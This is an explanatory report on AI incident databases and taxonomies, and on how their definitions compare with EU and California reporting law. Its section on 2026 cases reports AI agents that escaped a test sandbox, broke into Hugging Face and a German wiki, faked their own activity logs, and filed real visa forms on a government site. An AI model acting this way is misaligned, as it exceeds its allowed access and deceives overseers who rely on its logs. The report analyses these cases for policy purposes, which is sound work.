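# Making AI incident and hazard taxonomies interoperable across organisations

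## What do AI incident databases and taxonomies do, and when are they interoperable?

An AI incident database collects records of AI incidents, which are events in which an artificial intelligence system is involved in harm, such as a driverless car hitting a pedestrian or a face-recognition match putting the wrong person in jail. Developers, regulators and researchers search these databases to learn what has already gone wrong with similar systems. The approach is modelled on aviation. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) notes that airlines and their regulators have archived and analysed accidents in shared databases for decades, and partly credits this practice for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. To make the records searchable, database maintainers sort them with a taxonomy, a set of defined categories that usually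 form a hierarchy.

Several organisations keep separate collections of AI incidents, each with its own definitions, fields and categories. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot tells a customer to take twice the safe dose of a painkiller, and the customer spends a night in hospital. One organisation records the newspaper story in March under "false medical information" and names the pharmacy chain. Another records the lawsuit in September under "injury from a consumer service" and names the company that supplied the software. Anyone who merges the two collections will count two failures, and readers of the merged list could not easily tell that there was only one.

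Records are interoperable when organisations that keep them separately can exchange, combine and compare them without changing what they mean.

### The main public collections

The Responsible AI Collaborative exists to maintain the AI Incident Database (AIID), which the machine-learning researcher Sean McGregor began work on in 2018. Anyone can submit a link to a news story or other public document, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident or one already in the database. Each incident has a number and can include many reports. Incident 3, on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, had 18 reports in 2020. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives the total number of reports in May as 6,173. The highest incident number on the home page in mid-November 2026 was 1828, but incident numbers are labels and only a rough guide to how many incidents there are.

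The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository has a broader scope, so a public controversy over an algorithm that doesn't use AI can qualify. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to OECD's catalogue entry *AIAAIC Repository*, which describes it as independent of government and industry. Members of the public submit cases through AIAAIC's form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, and reviewers check them against a user guide. The repository's exact size is unclear. An undated beSpacific blog post, *AI, algorithmic, and automation incidents and controversies*, gives "1,000+" entries, which is only a minimum.

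By far the biggest of these collections comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. On 2 December 2026 OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards. An AI hazard, in OECD usage, is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Entries come from the news, and language models do most of the work that editors do at AIID. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the steps:

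1. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that cover the same happening. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and where the articles disagree with the group's label, the commonest label among them wins.
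4. Another model writes a title, a summary and tags from the three top-ranked articles, and checks whether the event matches one already on the list.

About 10 new entries a day come out at the end, according to one line of the OECD's page, or 30, according to another.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker takes all its incidents from AIID. The company Arcola AI runs AIID's reports through a language-model pipeline that gives them new labels for risk, cause, type of harm and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reported 1,600 incidents labelled this way in November 2026. Adding that figure to AIID's total would count the same incidents twice.

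### One incident as schema, taxonomy and ontology

Three tools turn a story like the pharmacy chatbot's into something a computer can search, and people often confuse them.

A schema is the list of fields that a record must or may contain, with their permitted values. For the pharmacy case, a schema might require a date, a country from a fixed list, the names of the system and the company that deployed it, and a short description, while making the number of people hurt optional. AIM's entries similarly have fields for industry, affected stakeholders, harm type and the task the AI system was performing. Two organisations that use the same schema will record the same kind of information in the same fields, but they may still use different words for it.

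A taxonomy supplies the labels used to classify an incident. The chatbot's advice falls under physical health in a taxonomy of harm. In a taxonomy of cause, it is labelled as caused by the AI system, unintentional, and occurring after the system went into use. Both sets of labels are correct. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two kinds of taxonomy and argues that a database can usefully carry several taxonomies at once because each helps answer a different question.

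An ontology is a machine-readable description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they relate, with rules that software can use to infer new facts. For the pharmacy case, it could specify that a chatbot is an AI system, a pharmacy chain is a retailer, an overdose is an injury to health, and any event in which an AI system's output leads to an injury to health is an AI incident. If someone then records that the chain's chatbot gave this advice and that the advice led to an overdose, the software can infer that the event is an AI incident. It can also return the event to a researcher searching for retailers whose AI systems have injured people, even though nobody entered either label. The person entering the facts still has to judge whether the advice led to the overdose.

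A risk taxonomy lists what might happen, and its categories fit imperfectly when they are used to classify incidents that have already happened. The MIT AI Risk Repository, for example, sorts risks from published sources into seven domains and 24 subdomains, and the MIT tracker reuses those categories for incidents. One incident can involve several risks. The pharmacy case involves both false information and a customer's over-reliance on a machine, and a coder (the person or model that assigns the categories) who may pick only one has to drop the other. Some risks also never show up as an incident. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* rates single incidents, so it misses harms that build up over many events, such as the loss of jobs to automation.

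AIID records harms that nobody has yet observed separately, as "issues". AIM lists incidents and hazards together, and its hazards can involve little that has actually happened. The only event behind one entry, dated 1 December 2026, was a former OpenAI researcher's warning that advanced AI could wipe up to $500 trillion off the value of the world's assets.

### Four levels of interoperability

Records can match at one level but not at the next, and each level has a different kind of obstacle. Identifiers and formats pose mainly technical problems, the meaning of terms poses semantic ones, and reporting practices pose institutional ones.

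Organisations need a shared identifier to tell when they are describing the same event. In cybersecurity, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures system (CVE) assigns numbers to publicly known software flaws, and other groups attach their own severity scores and research to those numbers. McGregor modelled AIID's incident numbers on CVE, but they only help where other organisations use them, and AIM's entries don't display them.

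Even a single database can split one event across entries or combine separate events in one entry. On 1 December 2026 AIM carried an entry about an AI-assisted breach of Canadian government networks that had forced public services to shut down. A second entry of the same date combined what looks like the same breach with a British test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network. Splitting becomes more likely over time because AIM's software adds articles to an entry for only four days. The OECD warns that anything published later will probably become a separate event, as would happen to the pharmacy customer's lawsuit. AIID's editorial guide has editors check for this mistake, but they still need a rule for where an incident starts and stops. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's open problems. If the chatbot gives 50 customers the same bad advice, it is unclear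 whether that is one incident or 50.

**Shared format.** Two organisations share a format when one's software can read the other's records. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ran into format problems in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they used AIID and AIM to answer the same question. AIID offers its complete database for download. AIM has no bulk download, and its website returns at most 100 results at a time, so the researchers had to search repeatedly with different dates and combine the results. Format problems are usually like this, tedious but solvable. The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy*, posted on its test site, would reduce some such work by asking contributors of taxonomies for machine-readable files and a unique identifier for every category.

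Interoperability requires shared meaning as well as a shared format, because two records in the same format can use the same word for different things. For example, AIAAIC's definition of "incident" includes events that only potentially cause harm, while the OECD's does not. People can also disagree when they apply the same categories to the same texts. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports of 10 AIID incidents and rated the severity of ten types of harm in each, following the same written instructions. Their agreement was 0.31 on a weighted form of kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The figure is imprecise because it comes from only two people and ten incidents. Still, the reviewers often disagreed about what "severe" meant despite having the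 same schema, taxonomy and evidence, and no file format would have resolved that disagreement.

**Shared reporting practice** is the last level, and it concerns who reports, about what, and under what pressure. Two databases could use the same definitions and still hold records that can't be compared, because one gets its cases from newspapers and the other from companies with a legal duty to report. At present, nearly all public records come from the press or from a few volunteers. The AI Incident Database (AIID) credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents on its *About* page, followed by anonymous contributors with a combined 156. AIID's contents must therefore depend a good deal on what one person has time to find.

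Companies know more about their own failures than journalists do, and McGregor had hoped that companies and governments would run linked databases of their own. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) concedes that after eight years this has not happened in the way he hoped, and he blames liability. Engineers need a frank internal account of how a chatbot hurt someone to fix the problem, but the injured person's lawyer would be eager to obtain the same account. Governments find it politically easier to collect reports of security flaws than reports of harm that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. Even reports required by law may not end up in one place. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the EU's AI Act go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to consolidate or publish them.

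### What people need interoperable records for

How much of this has to be in place depends on the use, and there are three main ones.

Exchanging single reports is the least demanding use. If a regulator in one country wants to warn a regulator in another about the pharmacy chatbot, a common identifier and a readable file are almost enough, because the recipient can read the description and assign its own category. AIID's design suits this use. McGregor decided early on against building "a single shared universal ontology" and let outside groups attach their own taxonomies to the numbered incidents, with each group's labels kept separate. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, proposes also linking incident reports to the registers in which some governments list the AI systems they use, so that an investigator could follow one system through its whole life.

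Pooling records to find patterns requires more of a taxonomy, because nobody reads every description and the analysis depends on the categories. AIID's freedom is a drawback here, since it hosts several taxonomies and, according to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of them to the whole database. Pooling across databases is harder still. Mengesha and colleagues searched both AIID and AIM for chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm among users in the United States, or failed to discourage it. For 2025 they found 12 matching entries in AIID and 77 in AIM. Simply adding these would give 89, but once the team had removed duplicates and general stories about the danger, AIM's 77 entries came down to three individual cases. Six of AIID's 12 were individual cases, and the other six were safety tests and general stories.

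Comparing trends over time is the most demanding use, since records have to mean the same thing in different years as well as in different places. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely they use AI, and how often each use does harm. In their example, they use percentages published by OpenAI and figures on user numbers and web traffic to estimate that harmful chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. All conversations in which users sought support on those subjects rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so total harm grew while harm per conversation fell by nearly half. These estimates are rough and rely heavily on OpenAI's data, but a database that only counts incidents could not have separated these two changes.

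A biased source can still show a trend if the bias stays the same from year to year, because a constant bias largely cancels out when years are compared. The bias in the existing collections does not stay the same. The OECD replaced AIM's sorting method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries since. AIID's editors add old events as they find them. According to the AI Incident Database (2026), the records added in spring 2026 included faked videos of Croatian public figures from 2023 and 2024. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) accordingly warns that the totals for past years keep changing. A chart of AIID's incidents by the year they happened would show a different total for 2024 if it were made in late 2026 rather than early 2025.

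## Do the databases and laws count the same events?

Suppose the pharmacy customer doubts the chatbot's advice, rings a doctor and takes the normal dose. The chatbot has failed in the same way as before, but nobody is harmed. AIID's definition of an incident includes harm that nearly happened, so its editors could list the event. The OECD would class it as a hazard. The EU and California reporting laws would almost certainly not cover it, because they deal mainly with harm that has already happened.

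### Six definitions compared

Databases use their definitions to decide which events to list, whereas legal definitions determine what a company must report to the authorities. The EU's AI Act uses "serious incident", and California's SB 53, a law on developers of the most powerful ("frontier") models, uses "critical safety incident". New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which applies from 2027, originally set a threshold of 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues report that legislators later replaced this with California's definition.

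The table is based on the wording that Sidhu and colleagues collected and the notes to the OECD's definitions in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024).

| Definition | Actual or potential harm | Kinds of harm | Minimum severity | Link to AI | Must the event be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Either | People, property, environment | None | An AI system is "implicated"; an allegation is enough | No, but editors work from public documents |
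| AIAAIC incident | Either | Any, if the event is a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis | None stated | None stated | Yes |
| OECD AI incident | Actual | Health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities, environment | None | AI leads to the harm "directly or indirectly" | No |
| OECD AI hazard | Potential | Same as OECD incident | None | AI "could plausibly lead" to the harm | No |
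| EU serious incident | Actual | Health, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property, environment | Death or serious harm, except for rights | Same as OECD incident | No |
| California and New York critical safety incident | Actual, with one exception | Death, bodily injury, catastrophic harm | Any bodily injury in two of the four clauses | One of four specified events involving a frontier model | No |

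The biggest difference concerns events that could have caused harm but didn't. AIID lists Uber's self-driving cars running red lights as Incident 8, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives this as an example of near harm. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, so the same event adds to the incident total in one database and to the hazard total in the other.

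Three of the four clauses in California's definition require harm. They cover tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The fourth clause requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. It excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

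The OECD's list of harms covers much more than it appears to in a table. Perset and Aranda's notes place psychological harm under health, disinformation and hate speech under rights, and financial loss under property. The OECD also sets no minimum amount of harm. On a literal reading, a shop's chatbot that wrongly promises a customer a $50 refund has caused an AI incident, because the shop has lost money.

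The EU sets a higher bar for some kinds of harm. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, but a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights counts whether or not it is serious. The OECD also has a narrower category, "serious AI incident", which Perset and Aranda say aligns with the EU's proposal, but a violation of rights must be serious to count under it. A minor breach of discrimination law by a hiring system could therefore be a serious incident in the EU but not a "serious AI incident" under the OECD's definition.

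Definitions also differ in how much evidence they require that AI caused the harm. AIID accepts allegations, so it can count a lawsuit's claim that a chatbot drove someone to suicide as an incident once a newspaper reports it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU's draft guidance on high-risk systems says a provider's duty to report begins once it has established a causal link or found one reasonably likely, and a company could dispute that link for years. AIAAIC's definition doesn't mention AI, which suits a repository that also covers ordinary algorithms.

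Only AIAAIC requires that the event become public. Reports under California's SB 53 go to the state's emergency office, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish them. An event known only from such a report would meet the law's definition but not AIAAIC's.

### "Hazard" as an event and as a source of risk

Engineers may misunderstand the OECD's hazard figures. In the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a hazard is a potential source of harm, whereas the OECD uses the word for an event or circumstance. If a driverless car's camera can't recognise red lights at dusk, the faulty camera is a hazard in the ISO sense. If the car then runs a red light and hits nobody, the OECD would call that event a hazard, while an engineer would call it a near miss.

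The OECD's own notes blur the distinction. Under them, hazards can include AI-related risks and "elements of the design, training, and operating context" of a system, so the camera would also count as a hazard. An engineer's log would list the camera once, however many red lights the car ran, while a monitor of events could list a hazard for every light, so adding the two lists together would mix causes with their effects.

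AIID's editors plan to bring their "issues" into line with the OECD's hazards. Paeth and colleagues expect "hazard" to become the dominant term, partly because people who work on product safety already use it. But AIID counts near misses as incidents, so renaming issues as hazards wouldn't make its categories match the OECD's. Editors would also have to find the near misses among the incidents and move them out.

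### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had escaped a test environment during an internal evaluation. They broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

In the other case, Anthropic's agents filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's live website. They filed one in May and 19 in August, and officials had processed none when the problem was discovered, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the applications were incomplete.

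Only one verdict in the table is official, and it is marked. The others are readings of each definition's wording.

| Definition | Breach of Hugging Face | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| AIID incident | Yes | Borderline, as near harm |
| AIAAIC incident | Yes, once it became public | Borderline; public, but hardly a disruption or crisis |
| OECD AI incident | Yes, as harm to property | Probably not, unless the cost of clearing up counts |
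| OECD AI hazard | No, because harm occurred | Yes |
| EU serious incident | Unclear; OpenAI notified the EU | No |
| California critical safety incident | **Official verdict: no** | No |
| New York critical safety incident | No, if officials follow California; the law applies from 2027 | No, and the law applies from 2027 |

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 isn't meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. In these remarks, neither of them said which part of the definition the breach failed to meet.

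*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the public broadcaster KQED, says the incident fell outside the law because the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the statute's clause on deception. The other three clauses don't cover the incident because nobody died or was injured and the damage was nowhere near catastrophic.

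The deception clause is harder to dismiss. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research nonprofit METR, reports that the agents faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, so it arguably wasn't "designed to elicit" deception, and the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Whether the clause covers the episode would then depend on whether the episode showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, which reasonable people could dispute.

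Lawmakers chose this narrow scope. A California Assembly bill analysis lists an amendment to SB 53 that limited certain categories of critical safety incident to those that actually result in harm. OpenAI has since asked the state to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The breach was evidently too minor for the state's incident reports, but in November California's attorney general sued OpenAI over it, alleging that a lack of safeguards led to it (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

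The position in the EU is less clear. OpenAI notified the authorities there, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. But a company's decision to notify isn't an official finding that it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but future incidents may not be.

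The relevant reporting duty applies only once a company has put a model on the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible for the hijacking was an internal one that it never released. The EU's AI Office is investigating, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains the duty for high-risk systems but omits the separate one for general-purpose models.

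OpenAI's other dealings with the EU also leave the threshold unclear. The company filed a serious incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, although they stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. In a post on a training firm's blog, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required the report. Yet a Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as "RubyGems" after a public library of software code (*EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The number of reports the EU receives may therefore depend partly on how cautiously each company's lawyers read an unclear law.

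No authority seems to have ruled on whether the visa applications count under any of these definitions. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each affected agency, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Curi, Caputo and Fried report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (2026) that the White House then imposed its own reporting mandate. By Cross's account, the mandate requires AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately. If that is accurate, it adds another definition, which the visa applications would clearly meet because it depends on what the agent did, not on whether anyone was harmed.

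### One incident or many?

Two organisations could agree that the visa applications count and still disagree about whether they are one incident, two or 20.

*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) sets out AIID's approach to reports that don't identify a specific harm event. AIID had received at least nine reports about face recognition at Israeli checkpoints for Palestinians, but none described the software misidentifying a specific person. Under the rules at the time, the reports sat in a queue. Recording them as an "issue" would add them to the database without claiming that a harm event had occurred.

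They then considered what should happen if someone reported every misidentification. Recording each one as a separate incident would overwhelm the editors, so they proposed the "variant", a further incident that has the same causes as a known one, involves the same AI system and does similar harm. The first misidentification would be the incident and later ones its variants. Each variant would have its own identifier, combining the organisation that issues the number, the incident number and the variant number. The third variant of AIID's Incident 2000, for example, would be AIID:2000.3. Other countries' databases could issue numbers in the same format without clashing with AIID's.

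If the same fault lay behind all 20 visa applications, this approach would count them as one incident and 19 variants. Cross does report a common cause, the failure of practice websites to load. Reports often provide less evidence than this. Paeth and colleagues note that reports of crashes involving the same model of self-driving vehicle frequently lack the technical details editors need to tell one failure from another.

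When a database counts variants under a single incident, a face-recognition system that misidentifies one person and one that misidentifies 10,000 can each add one to the total. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a list of distinct failures, but the total would mislead anyone who used it to measure how many people AI has harmed.

Some incidents have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Paeth and colleagues point out that it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use or when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. An editor could record the scandal as one incident or record a separate incident for every family. Editors face a similar choice with disinformation campaigns. AIID has an entry for a single faked video of Olena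 Zelenska, Ukraine's first lady, and others for whole Russian campaigns that contain many such fakes. The OECD's definition permits either choice, because it covers "an event, circumstance or series of events" of any size.

Totals can differ greatly depending on whether they count database entries or instances of harm. In their study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to pick out matching entries in AIID and estimate how many instances of harm each one described. The 12 matching entries for 2025 described an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 instances.

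Nearly all of that total comes from two entries. Both are composite stories, meaning news reports about a general pattern. One covers a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other an assessment of chatbot characters on several platforms that seemed designed to promote harm. The six individual cases in the same list barely affect the total. The results look very different depending on what one counts:

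| What is counted | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM entries that match | 8 | 77 | Almost 10-fold |
| Individual cases in AIM | 1 | 3 | 3-fold |
| AIID entries that match | 2 | 12 | 6-fold |
| Individual cases in AIID | 2 | 6 | 3-fold |
| Instances of harm in the AIID entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold |

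Mengesha and colleagues use the database figures only as a lower bound, reasoning that true harm can't be less than what someone has already recorded. This is sound for the individual cases but less convincing for the 10,014, because a statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking describes the users, not the chatbot's answers. The team's main estimate, of 4 million conversations, doesn't depend on this figure.

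The paper's appendix attributes the gap between AIID and AIM mainly to how they gather and sort news. The two databases probably draw on many of the same articles. AIID's editors try to isolate separate incidents, though they sometimes put several related events under one title. AIM's software includes composite stories and accounts of possible weaknesses that don't meet the OECD's definition of an incident. If AIM had applied that definition more strictly and merged its duplicates, the 77 entries would have been much fewer.

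Mislabelling a total can be just as misleading. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, AIM contained 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Calling all 14,530 "AI incidents" would have overstated the number of incidents by 58%.

The proposed remedy is to define what is being counted before consulting any database. The researcher specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. "How many conversations?" and "How many suicides?" then become separate questions, and the researcher can apply either one to both databases. This works for a researcher with time to read and recount the entries, but it doesn't help with the totals on the databases' own websites.

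### The case for one definition, and for several

Sidhu and colleagues think definitions need to converge more than taxonomies do. A database can hold several taxonomies side by side, but a legal definition creates obligations, and companies that work in several countries have difficulty when those obligations conflict. Some legal definitions are already converging. New York adopted California's wording, and the European Commission aims to align its draft guidance with the OECD's framework "wherever possible".

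A common definition could also close gaps in the reporting rules. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The rules would then clearly cover the Hugging Face breach, and the legal definitions would be closer to AIID's.

A definition that helps engineers learn from incidents may work badly for enforcement. Engineers want to hear about near misses, since the same fault may injure someone next time. A regulator that can impose fines needs a threshold that companies can apply with some certainty and that doesn't bring in more trivial reports than its staff can handle. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, find that proposed reporting systems have different and even conflicting policy goals, so one threshold is unlikely to suit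 them all. The OECD doesn't try to impose one. Perset and Aranda say that each jurisdiction should decide which incidents and hazards to address.

McGregor and colleagues favour two tiers, partly because of the incentives. If a country fines companies for failing to disclose incidents, a lower tier lets a company report an event first and argue about its classification later, perhaps with penalties waived. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already has something similar. According to Hennis, signatories use information about near misses when they assess risks, but are required to report only serious incidents.

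The case for several thresholds seems stronger, provided that organisations record the facts of an event separately from their decision about whether it counts. For the Hugging Face breach, they could record that it damaged a company's systems, injured nobody and began in an internal evaluation. Anyone could then apply California's test, the OECD's or AIID's to the same record and see why the results differ, which a single label such as "incident" or "not reportable" would not allow.

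Separate fields can't help with events that nobody records, though. California's law didn't require a report on the Hugging Face breach, and whatever OpenAI told the EU went to officials. The public knows about the breach because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it.

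## Do they describe and sort an event in the same way?

Two databases can both accept the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice as an incident and still record different facts about it. AIAAIC's record would have columns for country and sector. AIID's basic record has neither, but it names the people harmed. Anyone who merged the two would have to go back to the news reports to fill the gaps.

### The fields AIID and AIAAIC share

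*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared AIID and AIAAIC column by column, using data from May 2024. The two databases shared six fields: an ID number, a title, a description, a date, the system's deployer and its developer. AIID had one further field, for the people or groups allegedly harmed or nearly harmed. AIAAIC had 12 that AIID lacked, including country, sector, the system's name and purpose, and two fields for harm.

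Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, repeated the exercise with data from September 2024 and counted only five. This time they marked AIAAIC as having no incident summary, although their list of its columns includes one called "Description/links". The total is five or six, depending on whether a column that mixes descriptions with links qualifies as a summary.

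Fields with matching names can still hold different information. *Why We Need to Know More* (Turri and Dzombak, 2022) compared the databases and found that AIID had a beginning date and an ending date, while AIAAIC had only a year, which does little to show whether two records describe the same crash. AIID also names an "alleged" deployer, while AIAAIC names a deployer without that qualifier. Some columns are hard to search even within one database. In AIAAIC's country column, Agarwal and Nene counted 424 incidents marked "USA" and 26 marked "USA; Global", so a search for exactly "USA" would miss the 26.

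The count of six still seems right for the basic records. According to the AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies*, AIID still stores the sector separately, in a taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Turri and Dzombak counted such add-on fields as part of AIID, so they found location and sector in both databases. But CSET stopped after annotating nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, so its sector field must be empty for most of the database.

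Outsiders can't always read the fields that do exist. In 2024, AIAAIC showed its harm data only to premium members, which is an institutional rather than a technical obstacle.

Agarwal and Nene propose a standard schema of 30 fields, four of which would hold confidential details about the person reporting. Both databases lacked six of these fields: the version of the AI application, the severity of the incident, its cause, and harm to property, to mental health and to human rights. The OECD has also published its own reporting criteria. Even with a common schema, databases would need agreed categories for a field such as "cause".

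### Taxonomies of cause and taxonomies of harm

*Goals, Methods and Failures* (GMF) is a taxonomy of technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed it for news reports, which rarely explain what went wrong inside a system. The coder works from what the reports say towards what they leave out:

1. The coder reads off the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition, which the reports nearly always give.
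2. The coder looks up earlier incidents with the same goal, and uses their labels and general technical knowledge to infer which methods the system probably used.
3. The coder infers the likely technical failure from the goal, the methods and the failures recorded for similar incidents.

Coders mark each label "known" or "potential" and attach the passage that supports it and a comment explaining the choice. In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential". Incidents averaged 1.2 goals but 3.8 failure causes, presumably because coders who can't see inside a system have to leave several explanations open.

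Looking up earlier labels is sensible when there is little evidence, but it can spread a mistake in one record to later ones. Two coders may also agree because both copied the same precedent.

GMF is also hard to apply to misuse. A faked video that fools voters has worked as its maker intended, so there may be no technical failure to record. Paeth and colleagues suggest that coders not apply GMF to such incidents. By their count, it covered 188 of the more than 750 incidents then in AIID.

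The MIT AI Risk Repository's causal taxonomy uses three broader criteria: whether a human or an AI system caused the problem, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. Each criterion also has an "other" option. For the first, "other" includes cases that arise from the interaction between people and an AI system and cases where the source is unclear.

Under CSET's taxonomy, an event counts as AI harm only if (1) an entity experienced (2) a harm event or harm issue that (3) someone can directly link to the behaviour of (4) an AI system. Some incidents in the AI Incident Database don't meet this definition, according to the database itself. CSET then separates tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, which often depends on social norms. It's hard to be sure that an intangible harm occurred. Paeth and colleagues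 give the example of YouTube recommending election-fraud videos mainly to people who already doubted the result. This was plainly a danger to society, but it's less clear whether it harmed any single viewer.

The harm fields that Agarwal and Nene found in AIAAIC divide harms by who suffers them. "External" harms affect individuals, society or the environment. "Internal" harms fall on an organisation and can be strategic or reputational, operational, financial, or legal. A company that loses customers after its chatbot insults them has suffered an internal harm. The MIT tracker lists 13 harms, each rated on five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative took ten from CSET and added psychological harm, harm to people's knowledge and beliefs ("epistemic harm"), and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

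The MIT repository's domain taxonomy is the hardest to place. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) say in *The AI Risk Repository* that it sorts risks by their effects. Some of its 24 subdomains describe effects, such as environmental harm, but others describe causes. "Lack of capability or robustness" is a technical weakness, and the subdomain for fraud and scams describes the culprit as much as the victim's loss. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the domains aren't mutually exclusive.

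MIT's taxonomies came out of an attempt to organise all the others. Slattery and colleagues searched the literature for documents that classify AI risks, found 74, and extracted 1,725 risks from them. An earlier version of their repository, from 2024, had 777 risks from 43 documents. Many of the 1,725 risks overlap, because documents often describe the same danger in different words. A single term can also refer to several dangers. "Privacy", for example, might refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data or to government surveillance.

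The documents covered an average of eight of the 24 subdomains each, with a range of one to 20. 7% mentioned the risks of many AI systems interacting, and 3% mentioned the welfare of AI systems. If one organisation adopted a narrow taxonomy and another a broad one, the first might record no events of a given type only because its taxonomy had no category for them.

### One mistranslation under five taxonomies

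Incident 72 in the AI Incident Database (AIID) is a good test case because the basic facts are simple. According to AIID's *Incidents involved as both Developer and Deployer*, a Palestinian man posted "Good morning" in Arabic on Facebook, and Facebook's translation software rendered it in Hebrew as "hurt them", which led to his arrest in Beitar Illit. Even here, AIID's title and description disagree slightly, since the title gives the mistranslation as "attack them".

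Pittaras and McGregor use this incident as their worked example and label its goal "Translation". The other labels in the table are interpretations based on each taxonomy's definitions, and the AIAAIC row uses that database's fields as of 2024.

| Taxonomy | What it asks | Plausible labels |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | What was the system for, how did it work, and what failed? | Goal: translation (known). Method: neural network (potential). Failure: biased training data (potential) |
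| MIT causal | Who or what caused it, was it intended, and when did it arise? | AI; unintentional; after deployment |
| CSET | Did an AI system's behaviour harm someone, and how? | Yes; violation of one man's rights |
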